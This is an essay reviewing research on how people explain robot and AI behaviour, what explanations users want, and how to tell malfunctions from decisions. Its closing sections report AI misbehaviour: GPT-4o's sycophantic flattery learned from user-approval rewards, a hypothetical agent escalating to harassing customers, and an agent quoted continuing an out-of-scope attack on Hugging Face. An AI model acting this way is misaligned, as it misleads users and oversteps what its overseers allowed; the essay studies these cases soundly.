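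Chatbots and software agents have no body for people to judge by. *Beyond human-likeness* comes closer to their case because its 42 participants played games against a computer algorithm, as well as a person, a humanoid robot and a more machine-like robot. Participants attributed more of a mind to more human-like opponents, but in an exploratory analysis, how social an opponent seemed mattered at least as much. If that holds up, people may attribute reasons and intentions to a chatbot that converses fluently but not to a silent robot with a face. However, playing a game against an algorithm is very different from asking a chatbot for advice, and the participants weren't explaining any mistakes.

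### When does a failure look like a choice?

Besides appearance and sociability, a machine's behaviour around people also seems to influence how they interpret it. The American Psychological Association's *Human-like robots may be perceived as having mental states* describes three experiments with 119 participants. When a robot appeared to engage with people and show emotions, participants were more inclined to think that it acted on its own beliefs and desires rather than on its program. This fits the high scores for iCub's encounters with one other person.

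Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019), in *When robots appear to have a mind*, studied reactions to Nao robots using a psychological theory of how people judge one another's failures. Observers attributed more agency to a robot when it seemed to fail for lack of effort than for lack of ability. The same distinction applies to people, since a pupil who didn't study could have done otherwise, unlike one who can't follow the lesson. So a robot that stops short of a doorway it could easily pass through may seem to be refusing, while one that drives into the door frame looks incompetent or broken.

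Harm may push judgements in the same direction. Harris (2020) found that people explained harmful behaviour by non-human agents in more human terms than helpful behaviour, although the pattern reversed when they had to predict what the agents would do. Together with the burnt cake, this suggests that people look for an intention when a machine causes trouble. *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, 2026) describes how people also imagine hidden motives and risks when a robot makes an offer that is too good. They may suspect a trick before they consider a programming error, which could easily produce such an offer.

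Marchesi and colleagues found that participants with some familiarity with robots were slightly more likely to think of faults, as one would expect, but the difference was not significant (36.69, against 41.50 for those with none). Only 17 people were in the familiar group, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. It also asked about familiarity with robots in general. A nurse who has watched one robot go through the same doorway every day for a year has better evidence that something has changed, whatever she thinks about robots.

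The nurse's experience would give her some evidence about why the machine stopped, but a friendly face on it would not. A dead sensor could stop a plain trolley or a lifelike humanoid, and so could a rule against entering the ward. If the hospital replaced the trolley with a robot that turned its head towards the nurse as it stopped, she might become more confident that it had decided to stop, without having any better reason to think so.

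### Is it wrong to say that a robot "thinks"?

Some researchers object to describing machines in terms of beliefs and desires at all. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* states that social robots don't have beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense. If that is right, an explanation such as "It thinks the ward is closed" is literally false. It may also lead people to expect other abilities that usually go with thinking, and to trust the machine with tasks it can't do.

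People who explain a robot's behaviour by its beliefs can overestimate what it understands, as an experiment reported by Thellman and de Graaf shows. In the experiment, 155 people watched a video in which a man or woman tried to trick Pepper, a humanoid robot, by moving a ball from under one cup to another while the robot was looking away. About 19 per cent of the viewers explained what the robot did next by its belief that the human was deceiving it. According to Thellman and de Graaf, these viewers credited Pepper with too much, because robots mostly act on information about objects around them and have no working understanding of other minds. The same viewers were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a later negotiation task. The other 81 per cent didn't make this particular mistake, so the experiment shows a risk of mental language and not a general effect.

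The findings about cars raise a related worry. If people trust an explanation more because it mentions a purpose, a manufacturer could make a poor explanation more convincing by adding a purpose to it.

Dennett gives the usual reply, that talk of beliefs and desires can be worth using because it predicts behaviour, whether or not the machine has a mind. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* makes a similar allowance despite its denial, since designers can program a robot to act as if it had beliefs, and treating it that way may make it easier to work with. Thellman and de Graaf go further and recommend that robots explain their intentional actions in this language, because people already understand it. A decision tree might be more exact, but the nurse would have to learn to read it.

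Datteri (2025), in *Folk-Ontological Stances Towards Robots and Psychological Human Likeness*, argues that, on a plausible reading of "attribute", attributing a belief to a robot already means taking a position on whether the belief is real. But he leaves several positions open. A reductionist holds that something non-mental makes the statement true, such as an entry in the robot's map. A fictionalist treats the belief as part of a story, as a viewer does with Donald Duck's anger. Someone can also adopt the belief's existence as a working assumption without thinking it true, as people accept a premise for the sake of argument. Other researchers had suggested that these differences don't affect how well people predict a robot's behavior. Datteri replies that a lack of evidence for an effect is a reason to look for one.

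The reductionist reading is probably the most useful one for the nurse, because it lets her ask what in the machine corresponds to the belief. "It thinks there's a wall there" is a short and fairly accurate description of the sensor fault. "Thinks" also implies that the belief may be wrong, as it does when people talk about each other. Once she knows what the sensor is registering, she can again use the robot's goals to predict that it will try to go round. The learned habit is harder to describe this way. "It wants to avoid doorways" predicts where the robot will stop, but wrongly suggests that somebody gave the robot this aim.

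## When do users ask for reasons, and what do they ask?

According to Miller's survey, Malle holds that people ask for explanations for two reasons. They want to find meaning when something doesn't fit with what they already know, and an explanation might remove the contradiction. They also want to manage an interaction, since an explanation can bring people to a shared view of what happened and change what somebody believes, feels or does next. The nurse could have both motives, because a robot that stops in front of an open door makes no sense to her and she wants her supplies.

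Learning and finding meaning are related reasons for asking, since people want to be able to predict what surprised them. *Towards A Robot Explanation System* (Allspaw and Yanco, 2019) cites Malle as saying that knowing why something happened helps people predict it, especially when the behaviour is opaque.

Someone who suspects a fault asks for reasons to check for one. Stange and Kopp, in *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation*, observe that a user who can't follow a robot's decisions may suspect it of an error or, worse, of deliberately refusing to cooperate. Someone who already believes that the machine made a decision may want to contest it. *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) lists contesting decisions, judging a system's values and weighing its recommendations among the goals that understanding the system can serve.

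### A robot that can't reach the cup

For *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*, Han and Yanco (2020) showed 372 online participants a video in which someone asks a Baxter robot to hand over a cup, and the robot never gets hold of it. The cup was slightly out of reach, but the researchers didn't tell participants that. They then asked participants why they would want the robot to explain, and sorted the 353 written answers by theme.

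| Reason for wanting an explanation | Participants | Share of 372 |
|---|---|---|
| The failure didn't match what they expected | 98 | 26.3% |
| To confirm that the robot will do the task, do it correctly, or is capable of it | 82 | 22% |
| To understand the robot better | about 53 | 14.3% |
| To fix or help the robot, or get someone to fix it | 43 | 11.6% |
| To correct what they themselves had done | 21 | 5.6% |

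Contesting isn't among these five, which is unsurprising when only a cup is at stake. The answers also varied so much that Han and Yanco needed 106 themes to cover them, 55 of which came up only once. The percentages therefore show which motives came to mind, not how many people would have agreed with each if asked.

The robot's movements affected what people wanted to ask. In the six versions of the video, the robot did nothing, turned its head to the cup, or turned its head and repeatedly moved its arm towards the cup, each with or without a headshake. When the robot shook its head without moving its arm, participants took this as disobedience and wanted to know why it had disobeyed. If it kept moving its arm, they wanted to know what it was trying to do. If it did nothing, they asked about its earlier behaviour. When it both shook its head and moved its arm, fewer people mentioned their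 expectations and more wanted to repair the robot or check that it could do the job.

The obstacle was the same in all six versions, so a user's question may contain a guess about the answer, and a robot's gesture can prompt that guess. For example, nurses looking at the same robot with a failed sensor could ask either "Why won't it come in?" or "What's wrong with it?"

*The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations*, by Han, Yanco and Phillips, reports the main results for 366 participants. In every version, people agreed that the robot should explain itself. They wanted it to explain on the spot, much as a person would, with a short summary and answers to a few follow-up questions. The researchers repeated the study 15 months later, again with 366 people, and all the major conclusions held. Han and Yanco refer readers to this paper for the full account of their experiment, so the two publications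 should probably count as one piece of evidence.

### How surprise changes the odds

Unmet expectations ranked first on Han and Yanco's list, and a smaller study, *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, tried to measure their effect. In it, 33 students and academics looked at a picture of a kitchen with a robot in it and read up to six descriptions of chores. In each description, the robot did something likely to surprise them. As an example of such behavior, the researchers describe a user asking the robot to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is nearer to the table but goes to the dishwasher first and opens it. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation.

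Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). The paper describes this as being more than three times as likely to want one, but odds are not probabilities. The fitted equation is roughly

odds = 0.22 × 3.3^s

where *s* is the surprise rating. If the researchers entered the ratings as they stood, from 1 to 5, a person who isn't surprised at all has a 42 per cent chance of wanting an explanation. The chance rises to 71 per cent at a rating of 2 and 89 per cent at 3, after which there is little room left for it to grow. So mild surprise makes most of the difference.

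The equation rests on 120 answers from 33 people, each of whom answered at least three times. The reported regression doesn't account for these repeated answers, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the interval suggests. The robot in these scenarios always had a sensible reason for what it did, so the study can't show whether people want an explanation just as much when they think something has broken.

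Participants also rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness, again from 1 to 5. They preferred a short statement of the circumstances that mattered (4.38), such as that the robot in the dishwasher case can't open the door with its hands full. Ratings were lower when the explanation also mentioned a redundant action (4.06) or went through the robot's beliefs (3.88) or intentions (3.34) at length. Explanations that gave only the robot's next action (1.53) or only its overall goal (1.59) were rated lowest.

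Goals scored low here, although participants in the driving study liked explanations by purpose. A likely reason is that the user in the kitchen had set the goal herself, so she knew that the robot was clearing the table but not why the detour made sense. The nurse is in the same position, because she knows that the robot is there to deliver supplies.

The researchers' method for choosing which actions to explain builds on these results. The robot explains a step that a user wouldn't expect to follow the one before, then counts it as expected so that it doesn't repeat the explanation. This method handles surprising decisions, but because it checks only planned steps, it wouldn't flag a malfunction such as a dead sensor or a jammed wheel.

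Maria Riveiro and Serge Thill found that expectations play a similar role with a system that has no body, a text classifier (software that sorts texts into categories). *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies* (Riveiro, 2024) describes two of their projects. In the earlier one, they predicted that people would be content with a factual explanation (why the system gave this output) if the output was what they expected, and would want a counterfactual one (why it didn't give the output they expected) if it wasn't. The results supported only the prediction about expected outputs.

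Participants then said what explanations they wanted, one group by choosing from a list of types and another in their own words. *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems* reports that most participants wanted no explanation when the output matched their expectations, and the rest wanted to know which features of the text had led to it. When the output was unexpected, participants disagreed about which explanation they wanted, but the most common request was for a mechanistic explanation, meaning an account of how the system works.

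Philosophers' accounts of contrastive questions would have predicted more interest in the foil. Riveiro suggests that people may need the basics first and could use counterfactuals later. Another possible reason is that an unexpected label leaves the user unsure whether the classifier detected something she missed or made a mistake. "Why not sport?" presupposes that there is a reason, so when the system may be faulty, it is reasonable to ask "How does this thing work?", which doesn't presuppose anything.

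### After a mistake, and after a surprise that isn't one

*When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024) compares a wider range of situations. Lennart Wachowiak of King's College London and his co-workers registered their study plan in advance. They showed 186 participants 16 videos of people and robots, asking after each whether and how they wanted the robot to communicate. The videos, listed in *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses* (Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues, 2024), cover seven types of situation: success, error, inability, uncertainty, a suboptimal action, the violation of a social norm and unforeseen circumstances.

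Explaining why the robot acted as it did was one of the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except success. Other responses, such as an apology or a request for help, suited far fewer situations. How necessary people thought an explanation was also differed significantly between situations. The researchers found no significant correlations between people's preferences and the personal characteristics they tested, including general attitudes to robots.

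The videos include one about a robot with a broken wrist and one about a robot that takes a suboptimal path. People wanted to know why in both kinds of case, the malfunction and the questionable choice. Explaining why is therefore a safe default for a robot whenever something goes wrong. The finding is less helpful to a robot or hospital trying to work out whether the nurse suspects a malfunction or a questionable choice, because she would ask why either way.

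*Automated Rationale Generation* comes closer to separating the two. Its 65 participants, nearly all in the United States, compared two styles of commentary on a game of *Frogger*. For one style, the program had access only to the squares around the frog and produced short comments about the next move. For the other, it had access to the whole board and produced longer comments that said more about what might happen later.

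Participants preferred the detailed style to the short one by 46 to 17 for an imagined companion robot that had just made a mistake, and by 45 to 18 for one that had done something that "was not wrong, but unexpected". They wanted the detail to help fix the robot after a mistake and to understand it after a surprise. One participant hoped to better understand the steps that led to the mistake, so they could fix the robot's reasoning and keep it from making the same mistake again. Several who preferred the short style had the same aim, but thought going one step at a time would make the error easier to find.

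The researchers distinguish the wish to understand the robot, which they call a diagnostic motive, from the wish to fix or reprogram something. A person who believes the robot has failed wants to change the robot, while a person who believes it acted correctly but strangely is prepared to change her own understanding of it. The nurse doesn't know which she should do. If she assumes a failure, she will ask for the information a repairman would need, and she won't learn about the hospital's rule even from a good answer ("depth reading normal, motors normal"). If she assumes a decision, she may ask what the robot is thinking and get an answer about a nonexistent wall.

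The evidence for this difference is weaker than the tallies. It comes from the researchers' reading of open answers, and they don't report how many people gave each reason. Participants also had to imagine a companion robot failing, because the study only showed them a frog crossing a road.

This commentary may also be poorly suited to the repairs people want it for. The program learned to comment from recordings of human players explaining their own moves aloud, so its comments describe what a person might have been thinking in the same position. The researchers acknowledge that such rationales need not reveal how the agent actually decided. An owner who relied on them to fix the robot's reasoning could end up trying to correct steps the robot never took.

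### Disagreement, doubt and mistrust

A user can also want reasons when nothing has failed or surprised her. In *When to explain*, Krause and Vossen (2020) suggest that a user who explicitly asks for reasons may mistrust the decision, be unsure whether she has understood it, know too little about the subject to judge it, or just be curious. They also describe when an agent should explain without being asked. If it is uncertain, for instance because two solutions look equally good, it should say why its decision might be unreliable. If the user understands the agent's plan but disagrees with it, the agent should give her enough information to either agree or knowingly overrule it. The list is a proposal, and they offer no data for it.

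In *A Taxonomy of Explanation Types and Need Indicators in Human–Agent Collaborations*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) compiled a similar list by reviewing published research. They group the causes of a need for explanation by whether they centre on the agent's behaviour, the user's mental state or an external entity. They also separate introspective explanations, which concern the agent itself, from assistive ones, which help the user with her own task. An assistive explanation such as "You can collect the supplies at the door" might satisfy the nurse because it would solve her problem for today, but she still wouldn't know whether to report a fault.

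*REX* (2024), a study of robots that run into a conflict, change their plan and explain themselves, shows what people ask when a rule gets in their way. In one scenario, a user asks a robot to walk the dogs. Some participants found the explanations too general. As one put it, the robot said "my request conflicted with existing rules, but what rules?" The complaint is fair because, if the explanation is true, the participant now knows that the robot isn't broken, but not whether to rephrase the request, give up or object to the rule. Where the explanations covered both the conflict and the robot's way round it, 24 per cent of responses mentioned that the details helped people understand what the robot could do and how to adapt later requests.

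People who mistrust a system may ask about the people behind it rather than the system itself. Schmude and colleagues interviewed 24 people recruited from a job agency and an apartment complex where most residents were retired. Each interviewee considered one of two systems, an algorithm that predicts people's employment prospects or a health wristband for the care of older people, and had to decide whether an institution should adopt it. A researcher answered their questions in two 15-minute rounds. People who thought the system was risky asked about the intentions behind it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked.

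Perceived risk isn't quite the same as low trust, and 24 interviews can't establish how common the pattern is. The interviewees were judging a whole system rather than a single odd event. Still, they asked real questions and got real answers, which is unusual in this literature. If the pattern holds in the hospital, a nurse who suspects that management bought the robots to save on staff won't be satisfied with a report on the depth sensor, even if the sensor fully explains what happened.

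### Nineteen hundred questions for household robots

The largest collection of such questions comes from *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 100 people short videos of robots doing housework, such as folding clothes or cooking shrimp, and written lists of what a robot had done while its owner was out. Participants wrote questions they would want the robot to be able to answer, and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that the robot could answer each one. The researchers sorted the 1,893 questions into 12 categories and 70 subcategories.

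The largest category, 22.5 per cent of the questions, was about details of what the robot had done ("What kind of ingredients did you put in the salad?"). Another 12.7 per cent were about its abilities, and 11.3 per cent were requests to assess its performance. Only 190, about a tenth, were why-questions. Of those, 26 were about why the robot had failed or been unable to do something, such as "Why did you bump into the bed?" Only 28 per cent of the why-questions included the alternative the person had in mind, so a robot would have to guess it for the rest.

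Why-questions also ranked second to last in importance, with an average of 3.58, just above questions about the robot's mental state (3.53). People gave the highest ratings to questions about how the robot would deal with potential problems and make sure it was acting correctly (4.01).

This seems to clash with the finding that people want a why-explanation in nearly every situation. The most likely reason is the choice of videos, which came from publicly available demos where the robots mostly succeed. In the 2024 study, success was the only situation where a why-explanation wasn't among the top two responses. People who have just watched a robot make a bed successfully have little reason to ask why it did so, but they may well wonder what it would do if there were a cat in the bed.

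The gap between the top category and the why-questions is less impressive for two other reasons. First, the researchers put "How did you decide...?" and "How did you know...?" in separate categories, although an answer to either would often answer a why-question too, and people rated the "how did you know" questions significantly higher than the why-questions. Second, the gap is 0.43 points, which is smaller than the standard deviation of participants' general rating levels (0.58).

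People's questions also depended on what they had already been told. After reading a list of the robot's activities, they devoted 36 per cent of their questions to details of what it had done, compared with 16 per cent after watching a video, which showed most of those details. An owner who finds a log entry that reads "stopped at doorway" will probably want to know which doorway, and for how long, before she asks why it stopped.

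Wachowiak and colleagues then compared the 76 participants who reported little experience with robots with the 24 who reported more. Among the less experienced, 23.3 per cent of questions were about what the robot had done and 9.8 per cent were about the state of its surroundings, compared with 15.7 and 3.1 per cent among the more experienced. The more experienced devoted a larger share of their questions to potential problems (by 4.6 percentage points), how the robot had made its decisions (3.5), its mental state (3.1) and its abilities (2.9).

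The "experienced" group is small and not very expert, since only four of the 100 participants had ever programmed a robot. The researchers report no significance tests for these differences. If they are real, a nurse who is new to robots may never use the word "why". She is more likely to ask what the robot is doing, or whether something is blocking the doorway. The second question is factual, but the answer could tell her a lot. "Nothing is in the way" would leave a rule, a habit or a fault as possible causes, while "there's a wall" would point to the sensor.

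No participant saw the same robot do the same task twice. Wachowiak and colleagues suspect that people first ask about a robot's abilities and then, as they get used to it, about departures from its normal behaviour, but they haven't yet tested this.

### Wanting an explanation is not the same as asking for one

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from people whom researchers prompted to ask for explanations. Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025) discuss how this prompting affects the answers in *Identifying Explanation Needs*. People who are offered an explanation tend to accept because doing so seems to have no downside, which earlier researchers called the "why-not mentality". An open question avoids that problem, but people then have to imagine what they might have wanted to know.

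In real use, explanations have drawbacks, and Riveiro mentions lost time, confusion and information overload. Nearly everyone in the cup experiment wanted an explanation, and 42 per cent of unsurprised people in the kitchen would apparently like one too. This may be partly because saying yes had none of those drawbacks. The differences between situations are more reliable than the overall levels, because a general readiness to say yes should affect all the situations about equally.

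Reviews of phone apps are better evidence of what people ask unprompted. In *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023), Unterbusch, Sadeghi and colleagues labelled 5,564 reviews and found that 285 (5.1 per cent) asked for an explanation. The share ranged from none of the 100 reviews of a fitness app to 15 of the 100 reviews of the McDonald's app.

| What the reviewer wanted explained | Reviews | Share of 285 |
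|---|---|---|
| Something the reviewer disliked, such as a change or a missing feature | 92 | 32.3% |
| The app's normal behaviour, including its outputs and its design | 59 | 20.7% |
| How to use the app | 53 | 18.6% |
| An error or failure | 44 | 15.4% |
| Business matters such as price, purpose and privacy | 37 | 13.0% |

The categories nearly match the distinction between a decision and a malfunction. "Why does the app force portrait mode?" is a question about a design decision, and the researchers class it under normal behaviour. They class "Is it a loading problem or a glitch??" under errors, as a question about the cause of a fault. They reason that when a question is about normal behaviour, the only problem is the user's lack of knowledge, which an explanation can solve. After an error, an explanation may help the user understand, but something still needs fixing.

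That division depends on the coders knowing which case they are looking at. One reviewer complained that her credit score had risen 10 points over three months and then dropped 7, which didn't make sense to her. The researchers use this as an example of a question about an algorithm's output, but it could equally be about a bug, and the reviewer had no way to tell.

The figure of 5.1 per cent is also less certain than it looks. When two people labelled the same 485 reviews, they agreed on 95 per cent, but mainly because most reviews obviously contain no such request. At least one person saw a request in 37 reviews, and both saw one in only 13 of those. The coders also left out rhetorical questions and pleas for help, and a stricter or looser rule would have changed the count.

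The 5.1 per cent figure is the share of reviews that contain a question, not the share of users who had one, and most people who are puzzled by an app don't write a review. To find out what they do instead, Deters and colleagues asked 66 people in late 2024 about the last three pieces of software they had used, what they had needed explained, and what they did and felt at the time. From the answers, the researchers compiled a catalogue of signs that a user needs an explanation: 17 in users' behaviour, 8 in system events, and 14 in emotions and physical reactions.

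More than half of the behaviours that participants described interrupted what they were trying to do. These were mainly clicking back and forth through the software and abandoning an action halfway. The most common system event was something out of the ordinary, such as an unusually long loading time. Participants reported negative emotions for over 60 per cent of their needs for explanation, most often annoyance, followed by anger. They reported curiosity 15 times.

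Participants described 163 needs for explanation, but the behaviours that Deters and colleagues matched to those needs include only one request to another person, which went to customer service. The researchers had asked what people did within the software, so questions to colleagues may not have been recorded. For the 35 needs that concerned the system's own behaviour, people most often repeated the same action or restarted the system. The researchers suggest that people repeated the action to find out by trial and error why the system had produced its result.

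These accounts rely on memory, and people may not remember or even notice everything they do. They also concern everyday software, such as Word or a navigation system, rather than chatbots or coding agents. Someone talking to a chatbot can easily ask it why, so she may do so more often than someone facing a silent trolley. Testing this would require chat logs, because app reviews and robot videos can't show it.

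Krause and Vossen argued in 2020 that most research on explanations assumed users would ask for them directly, and that a system relying on direct questions would miss many occasions when someone needs an explanation. They suggested that machines look for signs of confusion instead, such as lowered eyebrows with tightened eyelids, a rising intonation, or hesitation, where "um" marks greater uncertainty than "uh". In *When, What, and How to Explain?*, Wachowiak describes work on using people's gaze to detect confusion and its cause. According to Deters and colleagues, an earlier attempt to use biometric data to detect when people need an explanation gave some promising results but wasn't reliable enough to use.

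Even with a reliable detector of when someone needs an explanation, the robot would still have to work out what to explain. If the nurse frowns, walks round the machine and presses the restart button twice, her actions show that she needs an explanation, even if she says nothing. But she may have pressed restart because she thinks the machine is broken or because she doesn't know what else to try, and a record of her actions would look the same in both cases.

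## What counts as a malfunction when behaviour was learned?

Suppose a technician reads the robot's logs and finds that it learned in training to avoid doorways. The nurse now knows why it stopped, but she and the technician can still disagree about whether it is broken. She thinks it is, because it didn't bring the supplies, but he has tested every part and they all work.

Most philosophical accounts of malfunction compare what a thing does with what it is for. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015) starts from Karen Neander's view that a biological part functions properly when it can do what evolution selected it for, and malfunctions when it can't. For artefacts, the designer's specification takes the place of selection. Because malfunction depends on capacity, an anti-aircraft missile that misses once may still be working properly. A telephone doesn't malfunction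 by being a poor doorstop, because holding doors open isn't its proper purpose.

### Dysfunction and misfunction

Floridi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of malfunction. An individual object dysfunctions if it does its job less reliably or less well than one can justifiably expect of its type. A cheap dart gun that often misses doesn't dysfunction as long as other guns of the same model miss as often. An object misfunctions if it does its job but also causes avoidable harm. Their example is a film camera that takes good pictures but overheats and may burn the photographer.

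The word "avoidable" matters because many things that work well also do harm. An oven that scorches the kitchen floor misfunctions, since other ovens cook without doing so. Floridi and colleagues don't count a petrol car's exhaust as a misfunction, because the car can't burn petrol without polluting. They add that it may come to count as one as clean cars become common and affordable.

The dead sensor is clearly a dysfunction, because other robots of the same model get through the doorway. Following the hospital's rule is not a malfunction if the rule counts as part of the specification. The learned habit is harder to classify. If every robot of this model runs the same trained software, they all stop at doorways, and this one is no worse than its type. The habit isn't a typical misfunction either, because the robot does too little. The closest case in the paper is a camera model in which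 every copy fails to take pictures. No single camera dysfunctions, but somebody designed the model badly.

The paper's main argument is that individual copies of a program can't dysfunction or misfunction. They can't dysfunction because they all contain the same instructions, so on working hardware none can be less reliable than another. They can't misfunction because there are no normal copies without the side effect to compare them with. A whole program can misfunction, but only in comparison with another program, real or possible, that does the same job without the harm. If a programmer means to multiply *x* by *y* but writes *x* + *y*, the program adds correctly every time, and the error is the programmer's.

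In 2008, an update to the game *EVE Online* used a file name, boot.ini, that Windows also used for its start-up instructions. Several thousand computers then failed to start. Floridi and colleagues attribute this to bad design, as they do every software failure not caused by hardware. By their reasoning, the technician is right that the robot isn't broken, and the nurse should complain to the designer.

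### When nobody wrote the behaviour down

But the designer never designed the habit. De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, had already criticised the 2015 argument on more general grounds. They think it assumes that software is a self-contained unit and that engineers completely control a machine's behaviour through it. Modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault, and its operation depends on many people and other programs, so performance can vary without a hardware failure or a design error.

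Evidence from AI agents, which are systems that plan and use software tools to carry out tasks, gives this some support. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 faults from 40 open-source projects. It attributed 28.0 per cent to mismatches in data structure, such as when a language model's output isn't in the format the next program requires, and 21.9 per cent to changes in the outside software that an agent depends on. An agent can therefore stop working because someone else updated a package. A determined defender of the 2015 view could still call it a design error not to have prepared for that.

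With ordinary software, somebody states what the program should do, and everything below that statement must match it. A trained model has no such statement of its own, because its function comes from training. In *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025) therefore propose judging the model together with the data and training process that produced it, and counting errors in either of those as design errors. For example, it would be a design error if the robot's training data contained far too many collisions near doorways.

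This may identify a designer's error when the data was bad, but it doesn't settle every case. Buda and colleagues note that several models can score equally well on a test and still give contradictory answers about the same individual. A specification of 95 per cent accuracy doesn't determine which answer is right for that person. Similarly, the robot's makers may have specified "deliver supplies and avoid collisions" without mentioning doorways. A robot that avoids every doorway then meets the requirement to avoid collisions, but takes it too far.

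### Four cases instead of two

A more useful classification asks what somebody chose. If the maker or the hospital chose the behaviour itself, it is a rule. If they chose something else and knew, or had good reason to expect, that the behaviour would come with it, it is a side effect of a choice. A hospital might make its robots keep two metres away from people, for instance, knowing that they will get stuck whenever visitors gather at a door. If training produced the behaviour and nobody had good reason to expect it, it is an unintended learned behaviour. If a part or a program fails while the system is running, it is a runtime fault. The dead sensor is one, and so is an agent whose requests start to fail because it mishandles an expired login, a type of fault that Shah and colleagues describe. (Floridi and colleagues would call the login problem a design error. For the user who has to get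 it repaired, it is a fault.)

OpenAI's models offer an unusually clear example of unintended learned behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to a reward it had used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its uses of "goblin". The reward was meant to encourage playful language, but in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited, it tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above answers to the same problem that didn't.

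The habit also spread to responses where nobody had selected that personality. According to OpenAI, some of the rewarded answers went back into later training data, which made the model more likely to repeat it. The goblins appeared although nobody had asked for them and no component had broken.

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the goblin quirk, so the company added an instruction against goblins to Codex, its coding agent. If Codex now rarely mentions goblins, it is because of that instruction, which can be removed with a command OpenAI published. The same quirk can therefore be a learned behaviour in one product and be deliberately suppressed by a rule in another.

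The line between a side effect and an unintended learned behaviour is the hardest to draw, because all training involves choices, such as OpenAI's choice of the Nerdy reward. The difference is whether anyone could reasonably have foreseen the behaviour, and people can disagree about that even when they agree on all its causes.

### The flattering GPT-4o

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version.

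In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" while trying to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective. Three days later, it gave a more complicated explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that it believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

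OpenAI deliberately chose to reward approval from users, combine the changes and launch the update. Its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' feedback, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The model's flattery was the kind of answer that training had made more likely. It was not deliberate or required by a rule, since the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. It was not a runtime fault either, since neither account mentions a broken component.

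That leaves a side effect or an unintended learned behaviour, and a side effect fits slightly better. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and rewarding thumbs-up ratings is, fairly directly, rewarding the model for pleasing people. But nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and the testers' main worry was tone and style. Someone who gives that more weight will call it an unintended learned behaviour. If OpenAI had kept the update after that Sunday, the flattery would clearly have been a side effect, because the company would have known about it and decided to keep the product anyway.

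The episode also fits the 2015 definition of a misfunctioning program well. GPT-4o still answered questions, but its flattery was harmful, and the earlier version showed that the flattery was avoidable.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a way to state the problem more exactly. They divide a model's error on a task into a consistent part and an inconsistent part:

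error = bias² + variance

Suppose one robot always stops three metres short of the bed. Its bias is 3, its variance is 0 and its mean squared error is 9. Another robot stops in the right place on average, but its stopping points have a variance of 9. Its mean squared error is also 9, but all of it comes from inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues further divide bias into the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the makers intended. If OpenAI's account is right, the flattery is mostly in the second gap.

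This measure doesn't separate decisions from malfunctions, because a dead sensor can be as consistent as a rule. But it does reveal a type of failure that doesn't fit well into the four cases. A language model may get a question wrong once and right on the next attempt, without a fault occurring in between or a stable habit behind the error. The researchers drew at least 30 answers per question from models that are now several generations old, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that was inconsistent. So a user who tries again may get a better answer, and may wrongly conclude that the system had a glitch.

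### Whose intention settles it?

As Hägele and colleagues note, bias exists only relative to a target, so somebody has to say what the system was supposed to do. In the doorway example, the manufacturer wanted a robot that could enter any room, and the hospital wanted it kept out of one ward. Most people would let the hospital decide, since it runs the ward. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) likewise defines unintentional harm by what the operator of an agent wanted. In one of its examples, a company tells an agent to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that messages that make customers feel guilty work, and escalates to harassment. The company didn't want the harassment, so the harm was unintentional, although the agent was doing well at its assigned goal.

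Intentions are also easy to adjust afterwards. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, observes that almost any bad outcome can later pass for "unintended" unless somebody fixed the intention beforehand. He compares this with negligence law, where courts judge an action by what was knowable at the time. By this standard, OpenAI has a good case that the flattery was a departure from its intentions, because it had already put them in writing. For the goblins, the company cites no earlier rule about creatures, and readers have to take its word. (How far to trust a company's account is a question in its own right.)

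Judging behaviour by the system's own goals, if it has any, gives yet another result. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". If that note reflects what drove the agent, it went against its makers' intention through something very like a decision. The question "malfunction or decision?" therefore combines two separate questions, whether a system did what it was supposed to do and whether it decided to do what it did.

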